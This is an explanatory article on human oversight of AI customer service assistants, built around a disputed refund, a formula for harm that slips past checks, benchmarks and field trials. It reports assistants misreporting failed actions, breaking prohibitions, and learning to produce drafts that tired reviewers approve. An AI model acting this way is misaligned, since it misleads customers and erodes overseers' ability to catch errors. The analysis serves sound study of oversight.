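# Human agents alongside AI assistants in customer service: which ethical failures they prevent and which they do not

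## How people and AI assistants share customer service work

Customer service means answering customers' questions and settling problems such as late parcels, wrong bills and missing refunds. For a long time only people did this work, first by telephone and later also by email and chat. Companies then added simple chatbots to respond to customers before they reached a person. These programs matched a customer's words to a list of known topics and returned a prepared answer. Newer AI assistants run on large language models, which compose text by predicting one word after another. They can hold a conversation, look up an order and, in some systems, issue a refund.

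Human agents are the people who serve customers, whether the company employs them, hires them through an outsourcing firm or pays them per task. (Software companies also call their products "agents".) Many people still do this work. Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day during big sales, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

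Companies that combine people and software often say they keep a human in the loop. The phrase covers any arrangement in which a person drafts, approves, supervises or takes over part of the AI assistant's work. Which problems the person can notice and correct varies greatly between these roles.

### One disputed refund, five arrangements

Suppose a customer returns a coat that cost 140 euros. The company accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The coat arrived nine days after she ordered it, and she posted it back 26 days after that, so she is within the deadline. The AI assistant counts from the order date instead and wrongly tells her, in a polite and fluent reply, that she has missed the deadline and will get no refund.

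In the simplest arrangement, the AI assistant works alone until a conversation is escalated, or transferred to a human agent. Intercom, which sells an AI assistant called Fin, lets each company configure this transfer and choose when the software closes a conversation automatically. Escalation can also happen without a request from the customer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises companies to limit failed attempts and bring in a person when the software exceeds the limit, for example when it repeatedly fails to understand what the customer wants. Neither requests nor failure limits help a customer who believes the answer about the deadline, because she has no reason to ask for a person and the software has registered no failure.

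If the customer asks for a human agent, the agent can still grant the refund, provided the details of her case are passed on, which does not always happen. For *The Dark Side of AI-powered Service Interactions*, Castillo, Canhoto and Said interviewed 27 people in Malta about chatbots that had failed them. The interviews took place in 2019, before assistants built on language models were common. Some interviewees had to start again from the beginning when they reached a person. One, whose conversation closed without an answer, realised only in the interview that she had never tried to ask for a human representative.

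In the drafting arrangement, the human agent reads the AI assistant's text before the customer does. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool on Taobao. In the opening stage of a chat, it showed a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution to the human agent only. The agent could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a similar tool at an American software company. That tool also supplied links to internal documentation, and it made no suggestion where it had too little training data. In the coat example, the human agent has the order history on the same screen and can catch the error before it does any harm, but she can also send the draft with one click and move on to the next chat.

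Some companies let the AI assistant answer alone when its confidence is high and have it draft a reply for a human agent when its confidence is low. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) describes a telecommunications company whose chatbot replied by itself when its confidence score was above 0.95. Below that, an employee confirmed the suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one. The score reflected how reliably the software had recognised the customer's request, not whether the reply was right for her case. A refund request is easy to recognise, so under a rule like this the coat customer could receive a wrong reply without anyone having checked her dates.

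In the supervised arrangement, the AI assistant talks to the customer while a human agent watches and can take over. Taobao tried this in 2024, in a trial where each AI conversation had one named worker responsible for it. The worker had a monitoring screen but was also serving other customers, so an algorithm raised an alarm when a request went beyond what the AI assistant could handle or when the customer showed frustration or doubt. She could also step in on her own judgement. If the AI assistant gave a false deadline and the customer politely accepted it, there would probably be no alarm. The worker would have to spot the mistake herself, and by then the customer would have read it. She could still correct it minutes later, which is usually soon enough for a refund.

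A company may instead reserve certain actions for human approval. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each action the software can take by its financial impact and whether anyone can reverse it, and names cancelling orders and authorising large refunds as cases for human oversight. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a technical version, in which the software stops before the action and waits until a person approves or rejects it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends pausing only the risky actions and giving reviewers enough context and a set time to decide.

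An approval rule could miss a case like the coat. Suppose the company requires a person's consent for refunds above 100 euros. If the AI assistant had proposed to pay, a human agent would have seen the case. But the assistant refused, and because a refusal is only a message, nothing reached the approval queue. Such a limit protects the company from paying out wrongly but does little for a customer the company wrongly refuses to pay. The company could close this gap by sending refusals for approval as well, though its staff would then have more cases to review.

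Finally, a reviewer can read a sample of conversations days after they end. She sees each exchange in full and can correct the AI assistant's instructions, coach a colleague or write to the customer. At the software company in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers gave each human agent feedback every week, and they can review an AI assistant just as regularly. If the reviewer reads a random 2 percent of conversations, she has a one in fifty chance of reading the coat customer's. If the AI assistant makes the same mistake with 200 customers, the chance that she reads at least one of their conversations is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Sampling therefore does little to protect any one customer but is a good way to find a repeated fault, as long as the reviewer also has the delivery date and thinks to check it.

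### Five kinds of ethical failure

Miscounting days is an ordinary mistake that a tired human agent could also make. It becomes an ethical failure when it leads the company to wrong the customer. These wrongs fall into five kinds.

A company deceives customers when it gives them a false belief about something that matters to them, or fails to correct one when it easily could. Interviewees in a study by Castillo and colleagues gave the example of chatbots that type imperfectly on purpose to pass as human, which they called "dishonest". Companies can also conceal an employee's involvement. In one version of the chat that Gnewuch and colleagues tested, the chatbot described itself as automated and displayed a message that it was looking for an answer, when in fact an employee had stepped in.

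A customer loses agency when the company takes away her means of controlling what happens to her. One interviewee in Malta could not get past a chatbot that kept offering to help, and he waited at least an hour for a person.

Unfair treatment means giving customers with the same claim different outcomes for reasons that should not count. If two people return coats on the same day, and the company refunds the one who writes fluent, formal sentences but not the one who writes haltingly, it has treated the second customer unfairly.

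An AI assistant would breach a buyer's privacy if it gave their telephone number to a stranger who had typed in an order number copied from a discarded parcel label. OpenAI's guide recommends a filter that checks outgoing messages for personal data, but a filter can't distinguish a proper answer from a leak without information about who is asking.

The last kind is harm that no one takes responsibility for. The coat customer has lost 140 euros. The company blames its software supplier, the supplier blames the company's settings, and the human agent who took over at the end says she saw only the last two messages. All three may be telling the truth, but the customer has no one to hold accountable.

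Human agents can commit all five ethical failures. They can invent a deadline, keep a caller waiting until she hangs up, favour well-spoken customers, misuse an address or blame someone else. Whether adding a person to the process protects customers depends on what that person does.

### What customer agency consists of

Agency needs a closer definition than the other terms because researchers use the word loosely. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on how people interact with computers and found that few defined agency specifically. The meanings of the word ranged from the feeling of having caused something to real influence over a situation.

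*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) offers a more usable starting point. It judges general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT by how wide a choice they offer, how transparent they are, and how much room they leave to contest an answer. It explicitly excludes customer service bots, and a customer in a dispute needs more than these three things. Someone who dislikes an answer from ChatGPT can close the window and lose little, but the coat customer can't leave so easily because the company has both her coat and her money.

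Customer agency is a customer's ability to know what she is dealing with, to choose or refuse it, to get a hearing and contest a decision, and to leave. Two hard cases show how a customer can have some of these abilities without the others.

In one version of the story, the customer sent the coat back 40 days after delivery. The AI assistant identifies itself as software and correctly refuses the refund, but no button, number or address leads to a person. She has no alternative to the assistant and no way to contest the decision, and she can leave only by dropping her claim. Even if a human agent would also have refused her, she loses the chance of a hearing. This matters because she cannot tell from inside the chat whether the answer is correct, and the rule may have exceptions that the assistant never asked about, such as one for faulty coats. She would seem to lose nothing if she could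 easily check the answer, as with a shop's opening hours. Whatever the law entitles her to, a company could give her a hearing by email if somebody with authority reads the message and replies.

In the other case, the customer reaches a person who has no power to decide, which is common enough in ordinary service work. On Taobao, human agents follow standard procedures with predefined responses, and Ni and colleagues note that they have to contact the seller or a back-end system to get a proposed solution approved. Limited authority does not by itself defeat the customer's agency, because an agent can still give her a hearing by taking her argument to whoever decides and bringing back a reply to it. If the agent can only repeat the refusal in kinder words, the customer has not had a hearing, though she may feel that someone listened. Bennett and colleagues distinguish this experience of agency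 from its material side, which is missing here because nothing she said could have changed the outcome. If she also mistakes the conversation for a review of her case, the company has misled her as well as refused her.

### The usual measures and their blind spots

Companies judge their customer service by a few metrics, which can also affect what workers and software vendors are paid. Taobao paid its workers per chat and adjusted their pay for service performance. Intercom charges its clients for each conversation its software resolves.

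The customer rating is a score, usually from one to five, that the company asks for at the end of a chat. Most people ignore the request. In the two Taobao studies, customers rated 15 and 17 percent of chats. Some companies instead use the net promoter score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the human agent minus the percentage who would not. Both scores measure how customers felt about the service, so a customer who believes a false deadline may well give five points for a quick and courteous reply.

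The retrial rate is the share of customers who contact the company again about the same issue within a set time. Researchers use it to gauge whether the company solved the problem, and it is high even in ordinary operation. Ni and colleagues report 38 percent within three days, and Wang and colleagues report 43 percent within seven. The rate leaves out customers who give up, and it can also leave out those who phone after a failed chat. A user of Intercom's forum raised the second gap in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

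Handling time, or how long an agent takes to finish a conversation, averaged about 40 minutes at the software company and under eight minutes on Taobao. Taobao agents spent part of that time getting approval for a solution, so by this measure a human agent who immediately refuses a refund looks more efficient than one who obtains it.

The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Vendors prefer to report resolutions, but those counts can also include unsolved problems. Intercom's glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* separates a "hard" resolution, which the customer confirms, from a "soft" one, which the software records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom's staff explained that the company bills for a conversation when the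 customer gets an answer and does not ask for further help. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a client who requested better reporting pointed out that silence does not reliably show that the problem was solved, and that even a customer who confirms a resolution may later find out that the answer was wrong.

The coat example shows how several measures can miss the same failure. Suppose the AI assistant gives 100 customers the same false deadline, and 70 of them believe it or give up while 30 insist on a person. The containment rate is 70 percent. None of the 70 comes back, so they add nothing to the retrial rate. Their chats are short, and few of them leave a rating. If the company then adds a clear button for reaching a person, and all 100 customers press it and get their money, containment drops to zero and handling time goes up, so the service scores worse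 on both measures.

A low rating or a second contact can be a reason to review a conversation. To establish whether the company wronged the customer, someone has to compare what it told her with what was true and what it owed her, using transcripts, complaints and refund records.

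## What theory predicts about when a human check works

A human agent corrects a wrong reply only if it reaches her in time, she notices the error, and she is able and willing to fix it. If any step fails, the customer is no better off than if the AI assistant had worked alone. A short formula shows how much harm gets through when each step works fairly well but not perfectly.

### The check as a chain of chances

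Call a reply harmful if it commits one of the five ethical failures. Four numbers describe the check:

- p is the rate of harmful replies among everything the AI assistant sends or drafts.
- s is the share of harmful replies that come before a person in time.
- d is the chance that she recognises the harm in a reply she sees.
- a is the chance that, once she has recognised it, she has the power, time and will to correct it.

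The check removes a share s·d·a of the harmful replies, so the rate of harm left is p(1 − s·d·a).

If p is 2 percent, s is 0.6, d is 0.7 and a is 0.8, an AI assistant that handles 100,000 chats produces 2,000 harmful replies, counting one reply per chat. (These values are illustrative and don't come from any company.) Of these replies, 1,200 reach a human agent, who recognises 840 and corrects 672. The remaining 1,328, about two-thirds of the total, go uncorrected even though each step succeeds more often than not.

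| Change | Harmful replies left | Further replies corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,328 | – |
| s from 0.6 to 0.7 | 1,216 | 112 |
| d from 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,232 | 96 |
| a from 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,244 | 84 |
| s from 0.6 to 1 | 880 | 448 |
| d from 0.7 to 1 | 1,040 | 288 |
| a from 0.8 to 1 | 1,160 | 168 |

Raising s, d or a by the same amount prevents the most harm when the increase goes to the lowest of the three, which here is s. If any of them is zero, the check prevents no harm, however high the other two are. The approval rule in the coat example failed for this reason: refusals never reached the queue, so the reviewer's skill did not matter. A company can also lower p by improving the AI assistant itself. Halving p would leave 664 harmful replies. To match that through better checking alone, the company would have to raise s, d and a to about 0.87 each.

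Raising s is harder than it looks from the table, because alarms also go off for harmless chats. If the alarm flags 5 percent of the 98,000 harmless chats, human agents have to review those 4,900 plus the 1,200 harmful ones, a total of 6,100, and about one flag in five is correct. If a more sensitive alarm raises s to 0.9 but also flags 20 percent of harmless chats, the queue grows to 21,400, about one flag in twelve is correct, and customers who need a person wait longer. If the extra load lowers d from 0.7 to 0.45, human agents correct 648 harmful replies, fewer than before.

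The kind of case flagged matters as well as the number. An alarm triggered by customer anger tends to flag errors that the customer has already pointed out, which are easy for a reviewer to recognise. When a customer politely accepts a false deadline, the reviewer has to spot the error unaided. A company that measures d on flagged chats and then widens the alarm should therefore expect a lower d on the newly flagged chats.

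The formula also leaves out harm that the human agent adds. If she wrongly changes 5 percent of the 4,900 harmless replies in her queue, and each change harms a customer, she creates 245 new failures and the net benefit falls from 672 to 427. The formula counts every harm equally, whether the customer lost 140 euros or read a misleading sentence and lost nothing.

### What simulated tests show about p

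Much of the public evidence on how often AI assistants go wrong comes from simulated customer service. One language model plays a customer with a goal and some private facts. The AI assistant talks to this customer and looks up and changes fictional records, and a program compares the records with the correct result. Sierra, a company that builds AI assistants for customer service, launched the best-known test of this kind, τ-bench, in 2024. Its successor, τ²-bench, covers telephone support where the customer also has to do something, such as change a setting. Sierra's τ³-Bench adds live voice conversations and tasks that require searching large collections of company documents.

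Even the best assistants still fail about half of the document tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the banking tasks, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score at the start of December 2026, 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The top score was about 37 percent in an earlier measurement by Sierra.

Another family of tests uses customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep customer records. CRMArena-Pro, from 2025, mainly grades whether an assistant finds and gives the right answer, with a separate score for refusing to reveal confidential data. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) goes further and checks what the assistant did to the records. It tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks and counted a task as passed only if every check on it succeeded. Overall success ranged from 64.3 to 83.6 percent. Customer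 support was the hardest of the nine business areas, where systems averaged 56.4 percent and the best reached 68 percent. The leading system averaged 85.5 percent overall across three runs but passed only 78.2 percent of the tasks in all three, so two customers with the same request could get different outcomes by chance.

None of these failure rates is p, because a failure such as an unfinished booking may only mean that the customer has to try again. The closest figure to a rate of harm comes from 165 tasks in which Banerjee and colleagues specified something the assistant must not do, such as use another person's details. The systems broke a prohibition in 8.8 percent of these trials. The rate in ordinary conversations could well be lower, because this figure includes attempts that the software blocked and comes from tasks written around a prohibition.

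An assistant can also pass a test and still wrong the customer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains that to pass τ²-bench, an assistant must leave the right final records and tell the customer the right facts. A separate judgement of whether it followed company policy doesn't count toward the score. An assistant that gave the false deadline for the coat would fail because the records would contain no refund, but one that correctly refused a request and left the customer no way to reach a person would pass.

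Newer tests cover more of these wrongs. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer service cases and checks whether the assistant does what a written policy prescribes. Its simulated customers differ in how they react to a refusal. *CXBench* (2026) checks whether the assistant makes required disclosures and stays within limits on what it may promise. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) rates how fair the outcome, procedure and tone are in simulated complaints. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes cases where a system rejects a change and the assistant may still tell the customer it went through.

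Simulated customers are a weakness of these tests. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately, so a company that relies on such tests could miss the customers its assistant serves worst. Simulated customers can also make a task too easy, for example by volunteering a telephone number before the assistant asks for it (*UserProxyBench*, 2026). *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench also still contains tasks that nobody can solve.

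Some of p has little to do with the language model. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer to τ-bench who matched the same search. When the search tool returned only one record, two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changed the wrong person's account. Neither did when the tool returned every match. A human agent with the same faulty search screen could make the same mistake, and having her check the assistant would not reveal it.

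### Why people miss errors

A reviewer often sees too little to judge a reply. In one run of CRM-Agent-Bench, the assistant charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase while its messages looked correct. Grading the messages alone overstated success by about 11 percentage points for four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined closely. Even a careful supervisor who reads only the conversation would miss the same errors.

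People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators judging whether assistants in τ²-bench had complied with policy agreed with each other in only 65 to 74 percent of cases. Their judgements converged once the researchers asked only about outcomes. A reviewer may therefore reliably catch a missing refund but be unsure whether the assistant promised too much.

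Even when the evidence is on the screen, the AI assistant's answer can sway the human agent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on both and notes that people take fluent wording as a sign of accuracy. These errors are more likely when the assistant drafts the reply, because the agent reads a polished refusal before she has counted the days herself. Finding out how often reviewers miss errors takes experiments.

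Rare errors are harder to catch. If p is 2 percent, a human agent who reads 60 drafts a day meets a harmful one about once a day. If p falls to 0.2 percent, she meets one about every eight working days, and the harmless drafts in between give her good reason to trust the rest. Flags also become less informative. If s is still 0.6 and 5 percent of harmless chats are still flagged, only one flag in 43 is right. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance to argue that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, likewise call monitoring the part of supervision that people find hardest to keep up.

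Approval fatigue is a different problem. A person who has to approve too many requests stops paying attention to what she is approving. A company can cause this by sending every action for review, which is what Amazon meant when it warned about rubber stamps.

Skill also fades over months. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. In a contact centre, the AI assistant would handle the simple refunds and leave the disputed ones to people. Experienced agents would get less practice with the ordinary rules, and new agents might never learn them through easy cases. Both would then have to judge the cases where the rules are hardest to apply.

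Even so, a better AI assistant can leave customers better off. If p is 0.2 percent and nobody checks the replies, 200 of the 100,000 customers would receive harmful ones, compared with 1,328 in the first example. The irony matters most where the few remaining errors are severe or repeatedly affect the same kind of customer, because a company would most want a human agent to catch those errors, and the agent is least prepared to do so.

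### Why people who notice an error may not correct it

A human agent may recognise a wrong refusal but lack the authority to reverse it, as can happen on Taobao. She may also be too busy with other customers to respond to an alarm, or the action may already be final. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems and concluded that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the company sets up the system as well as on the model. Public reports cannot show how common each failure is, but they show that an approval step misses some of them.

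An agent's pay can discourage her from helping the customer. On Taobao, where workers earn money per chat, an agent who spends another 16 minutes getting a refund approved gives up the pay for about two average chats, unless she can serve someone else while she waits. Orders can have a stronger effect. If a company tells its agents to talk customers out of cancelling, an agent who sees the AI assistant blocking a cancellation follows those orders by not intervening. Then d may be close to 1 and a close to zero. Training her to spot errors better would change nothing, because she already sees that the assistant is blocking the cancellation.

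She may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The description fits the agent who sent the wrong draft about the coat if she had thirty seconds per message and no delivery date on her screen, but it fits less well if she had the date, the time and the authority and sent the draft anyway. The customer gains little when the blame falls on someone who can't repay her or change the system.

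### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People are largely unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. By assuming that people can, the policies also lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review the case.

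A weak check that corrects 672 replies helps 672 customers, but it is better than no check only if it does not change which AI assistant the company is willing to use. In the worked example, the check removes 33.6 percent of the harm. If having a person in the loop reassures the company enough to accept an assistant with a p above about 3 percent, when it would otherwise have insisted on 2 percent, customers end up worse off than with the better assistant and no check. Whether companies reason this way is an empirical question. But Green's demand for evidence applies well to customer service, where a company could estimate d and a before relying on them.

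### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that performing the check weakens it. Reviewing an AI system's work gives a person fewer occasions to look for evidence and reason through a problem, so she loses the abilities that reviewing requires. This loss can also affect the AI assistant. If a company treats each approval as a sign of quality and trains the assistant on it, the assistant learns to write more of the confident, easily skimmed drafts that tired reviewers approve.

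The evidence for this is suggestive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws together other people's research, much of it on programmers and people writing essays with AI. These users oversee a tool that works for them. A human agent in a contact centre checks replies on behalf of a customer and loses nothing if the customer goes without a refund, which may make her less careful still. But she may also handle many conversations without the AI assistant, which would keep her in practice.

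Their remedies address different steps. To keep d from falling, a company can have agents record their own decision before they see the draft. In the coat case, the agent would count the days first, which takes up some of the time the draft was meant to save. Regular work without AI preserves skill, while breaks and rotation limit fatigue. To keep a from falling, the company can drop targets that punish careful review and make sure that nobody who benefits from an approval gives it. Ordinary software can lower p by catching some errors without human judgement. For example, it can calculate a return deadline and block a draft that contradicts it.

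A company can measure d by planting known mistakes in the drafts and counting how many the agents catch, with a safeguard that stops any missed mistake from reaching a customer. If agents catch 35 of 50, the estimate of d is 0.7, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Tracking how often agents disagree with the AI assistant is easier but ambiguous, since a falling rate could mean that the drafts have improved or that the agents have stopped reading them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data against workers.

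They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas newer AI systems take actions that a person has to authorise while a plan unfolds. This reply is strong for the supervised arrangement but weaker for the drafting arrangement, where the human agent does judge text before anything happens. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can themselves be wrong or act as anchors, and that no interface will stop reviewers from getting exhausted. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that systems trained on people's preferences may learn to please tired reviewers. They also concede that users may dislike the friction their remedies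 introduce.

Baum and colleagues respond to the same weakness by moving much of the human work to an earlier point. Before the AI assistant acts, the person in charge sets rules, values and the conditions under which it must escalate, and she revises them after inspecting what happened. A retailer might specify that return periods run from delivery and that a person must confirm any refusal within ten days of the deadline. The first rule lowers p and the second raises s, and neither depends on an agent staying alert through a long series of chats. The approach can still fail if the manager leaves out a rule, the system misreads or breaks one, or the later inspection misses the resulting error. Unlike a moral crumple zone, it places responsibility on whoever set the assistant to work. She has to answer for the outcome, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take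 precautions.

### A simulation of overrides

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models the effect of partial human intervention, though in online shopping rather than customer service. It simulates an AI shopping assistant that chooses among six sellers' products on a platform. The assistant favours products near the top of the list and responds to sales language, and the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error to exploit these biases. Consumers' benefit, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, is 37.1 percent lower than in a market where nobody exploits the assistant.

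Affonso then let shoppers ignore the assistant at random and pick the best product themselves. The harm fell by 9 percent when they overrode 10 percent of its choices, and by 59 percent when they overrode half. In the formula, s is the override rate, and d and a both equal 1.

The model covers shoppers who decide for themselves, not staff who check an assistant for a company, so the percentages do not apply to a contact centre. It also overstates how well people judge, because every override selects the highest-quality product. That gives the shopper a benefit of 0.41 in the model's units, compared with an average of 0.303 in the market without exploitation. A real human agent would sometimes override a correct answer or replace one mistake with another. When Affonso removed the assistant's biases instead, the harm disappeared without any overrides.

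## Field experiments in which AI drafts and a person replies

When AI drafts replies, a human agent sees every suggestion before the customer does, so s in the formula above is close to 1. The open question is how well the agent judges the drafts. Three field experiments followed human agents who worked this way with real customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the American software company, Ni and colleagues studied Taobao, and Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School studied a company that sells subscriptions.

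All three experiments compared agents who had an AI assistant with agents who did not, so they measure what the software adds to a person's work. Because none had the AI assistant answer a group of customers alone, they cannot show how many of its mistakes the human agents kept from customers. A company that says a person makes the software safe is claiming that agents do this.

### How the trials worked

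The software company introduced its tool agent by agent, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. It had only two trainers and a limited budget, so colleagues on the same team started on different dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after she got the tool with the change among agents who did not have it. Their data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, including 1.2 million chats by the 1,636 agents who received access. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. Managers decided who started when, so they could have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. A small randomised pilot offers some reassurance, because the 22 agents who received the tool in the pilot improved about as much as those in the wider rollout. However, the researchers could not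 identify the pilot's control group, so they compared these 22 agents with other colleagues.

From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Taobao randomly assigned 2,895 agents to work with the tool and 3,045 to work without it. The study covers about 2.56 million chats, most of them about refunds. All the agents had less than a year's experience, so the trial's "top performers" were well-rated newcomers.

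The subscription company's trial was much smaller, with 138 agents and 256,934 conversations between December 2020 and November 2021. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the first agents got the tool on 18 January 2021 and the rest followed in stages. An agent's experience, workload and speed did not predict when she got the tool, which supports the claim that the order was random.

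### Faster replies, but few signs of better answers

At the software company, agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, a gain of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as the average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, an increase that could be due to chance, and the net promoter score did not change.

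The effects on Taobao were smaller. Access to the tool cut the time an agent needed to identify the problem by 8.2 percent, or about three seconds, and shortened the whole chat by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points from an average of 3.46 out of 5. These effects are averages that include agents who ignored the suggestions. Ni and colleagues estimate that moving from never using the suggestions to always using them would raise ratings by 0.18 points.

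The retrial rate on Taobao did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to make a change of more than about half a percentage point in either direction unlikely. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the rules the agents worked under, which stayed the same during the trial. A draft could help an agent propose the permitted solution sooner, but it gave her no authority to offer another one, so a customer wronged by the rules themselves got the same refusal a few seconds earlier. In the formula, the tool did not raise a, the chance that an agent who recognises a wrong can correct it.

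### Novices gained most and the best agents lost a little

The gains varied widely between agents. At the software company, the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Zhang and Narayandas found a similar effect at the subscription company, where access to the suggestions was worth nearly five months of experience, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of their study, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*.

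The tool seems to have spread the habits of good agents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. After the rollout, less skilled agents wrote more like their most skilled colleagues. The time savings were largest for fairly uncommon problems, which individual agents had rarely seen but the training data still covered.

The AI's drafts can protect customers, for example by teaching a new agent that a return period runs from delivery. But the tool copies whatever the company rewards, and the labels recorded outcomes such as resolution and handling time, not whether the customer had received what the company owed her. If a company's quickest agents save time by discouraging refund claims, a tool trained on their chats could teach new agents to do the same.

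The software company's trial also provides some evidence on whether agents lose their skills. The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied how agents worked without it. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster during an outage than before they had the tool. After three months, they were faster even without suggestions. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

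That counts against the prediction that people who rely on the tool soon become helpless without it. But the estimates are noisy, outages did not happen at random, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, which can also fall when agents have learned to give wrong answers confidently. A few months is too short to show whether agents who start with the tool ever learn to handle the hard cases alone.

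At the software company, the most skilled fifth of agents resolved a slightly smaller share of chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores once they had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the drafts distracted these agents or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they would have written a better one. These agents, like the others, also followed more suggestions over time. The developer trains the tool on their chats, so later versions could have fewer good examples to learn from if the best agents stop working out their own answers.

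On Taobao the differences were much larger. Ni and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. The retrial rate of the highest-rated agents also rose, by 0.9 percentage points. These agents used suggestions in only 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the lowest-rated fifth, so they had not trusted the drafts too much. Ni and colleagues think that the tool disrupted how they handled several customers at once. When they used it, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages, and more customers came back within ten minutes.

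Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. An agent who reaches the top fifth partly through a lucky month will probably score lower the next month, with or without a new tool, and an unlucky agent at the bottom will probably recover. A comparison with untreated agents in the same fifth would remove this effect. The published regressions adjust for changes that affect all agents on a given day, but they list no separate adjustment for changes over time in each fifth, so some of the 0.81-point gain and the 0.28-point loss may not be due to the tool. The rise in retrials is less likely to be regression to the mean because Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings, not their retrials. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean and found no strong sign of it, but they checked only issues resolved per hour, not the quality measures that fell.

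### Friendlier conversations

Customers of the software company became more polite, with the average tone of their messages rising by 0.18 on a scale from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), a large change for this measure. At the subscription company, agents with the tool replied 22 percent faster and wrote more messages. A language model classified those messages as containing more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest increase in empathy.

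How much the suggestions helped depended on what the customer wanted. When customers asked to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped agents find out why and offer alternatives, and the customers' tone improved. A customer who is leaving because of the price may be glad to hear of a cheaper plan. But if another customer has already decided to leave and must turn down three offers before the agent acts, she has lost some control over the decision, however kind the agent is. Researchers can't tell these two customers apart by tone, so they would need to record whether each customer got the cancellation she asked for and how often she had to ask.

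When customers complained again about the same problem, AI suggestions helped agents answer faster but barely improved the customers' tone. These complaints came from recurring faults in the company's operations, such as delivery problems, which a better-worded message could not fix.

Speed could even do harm when a customer had come from a chatbot that failed to help her. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that when the human agent replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and that slower replies improved their tone. (On Taobao, in the trial where people supervised the AI assistant, human agents could rescue chats that failed for technical reasons but had less success with very upset customers, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.)

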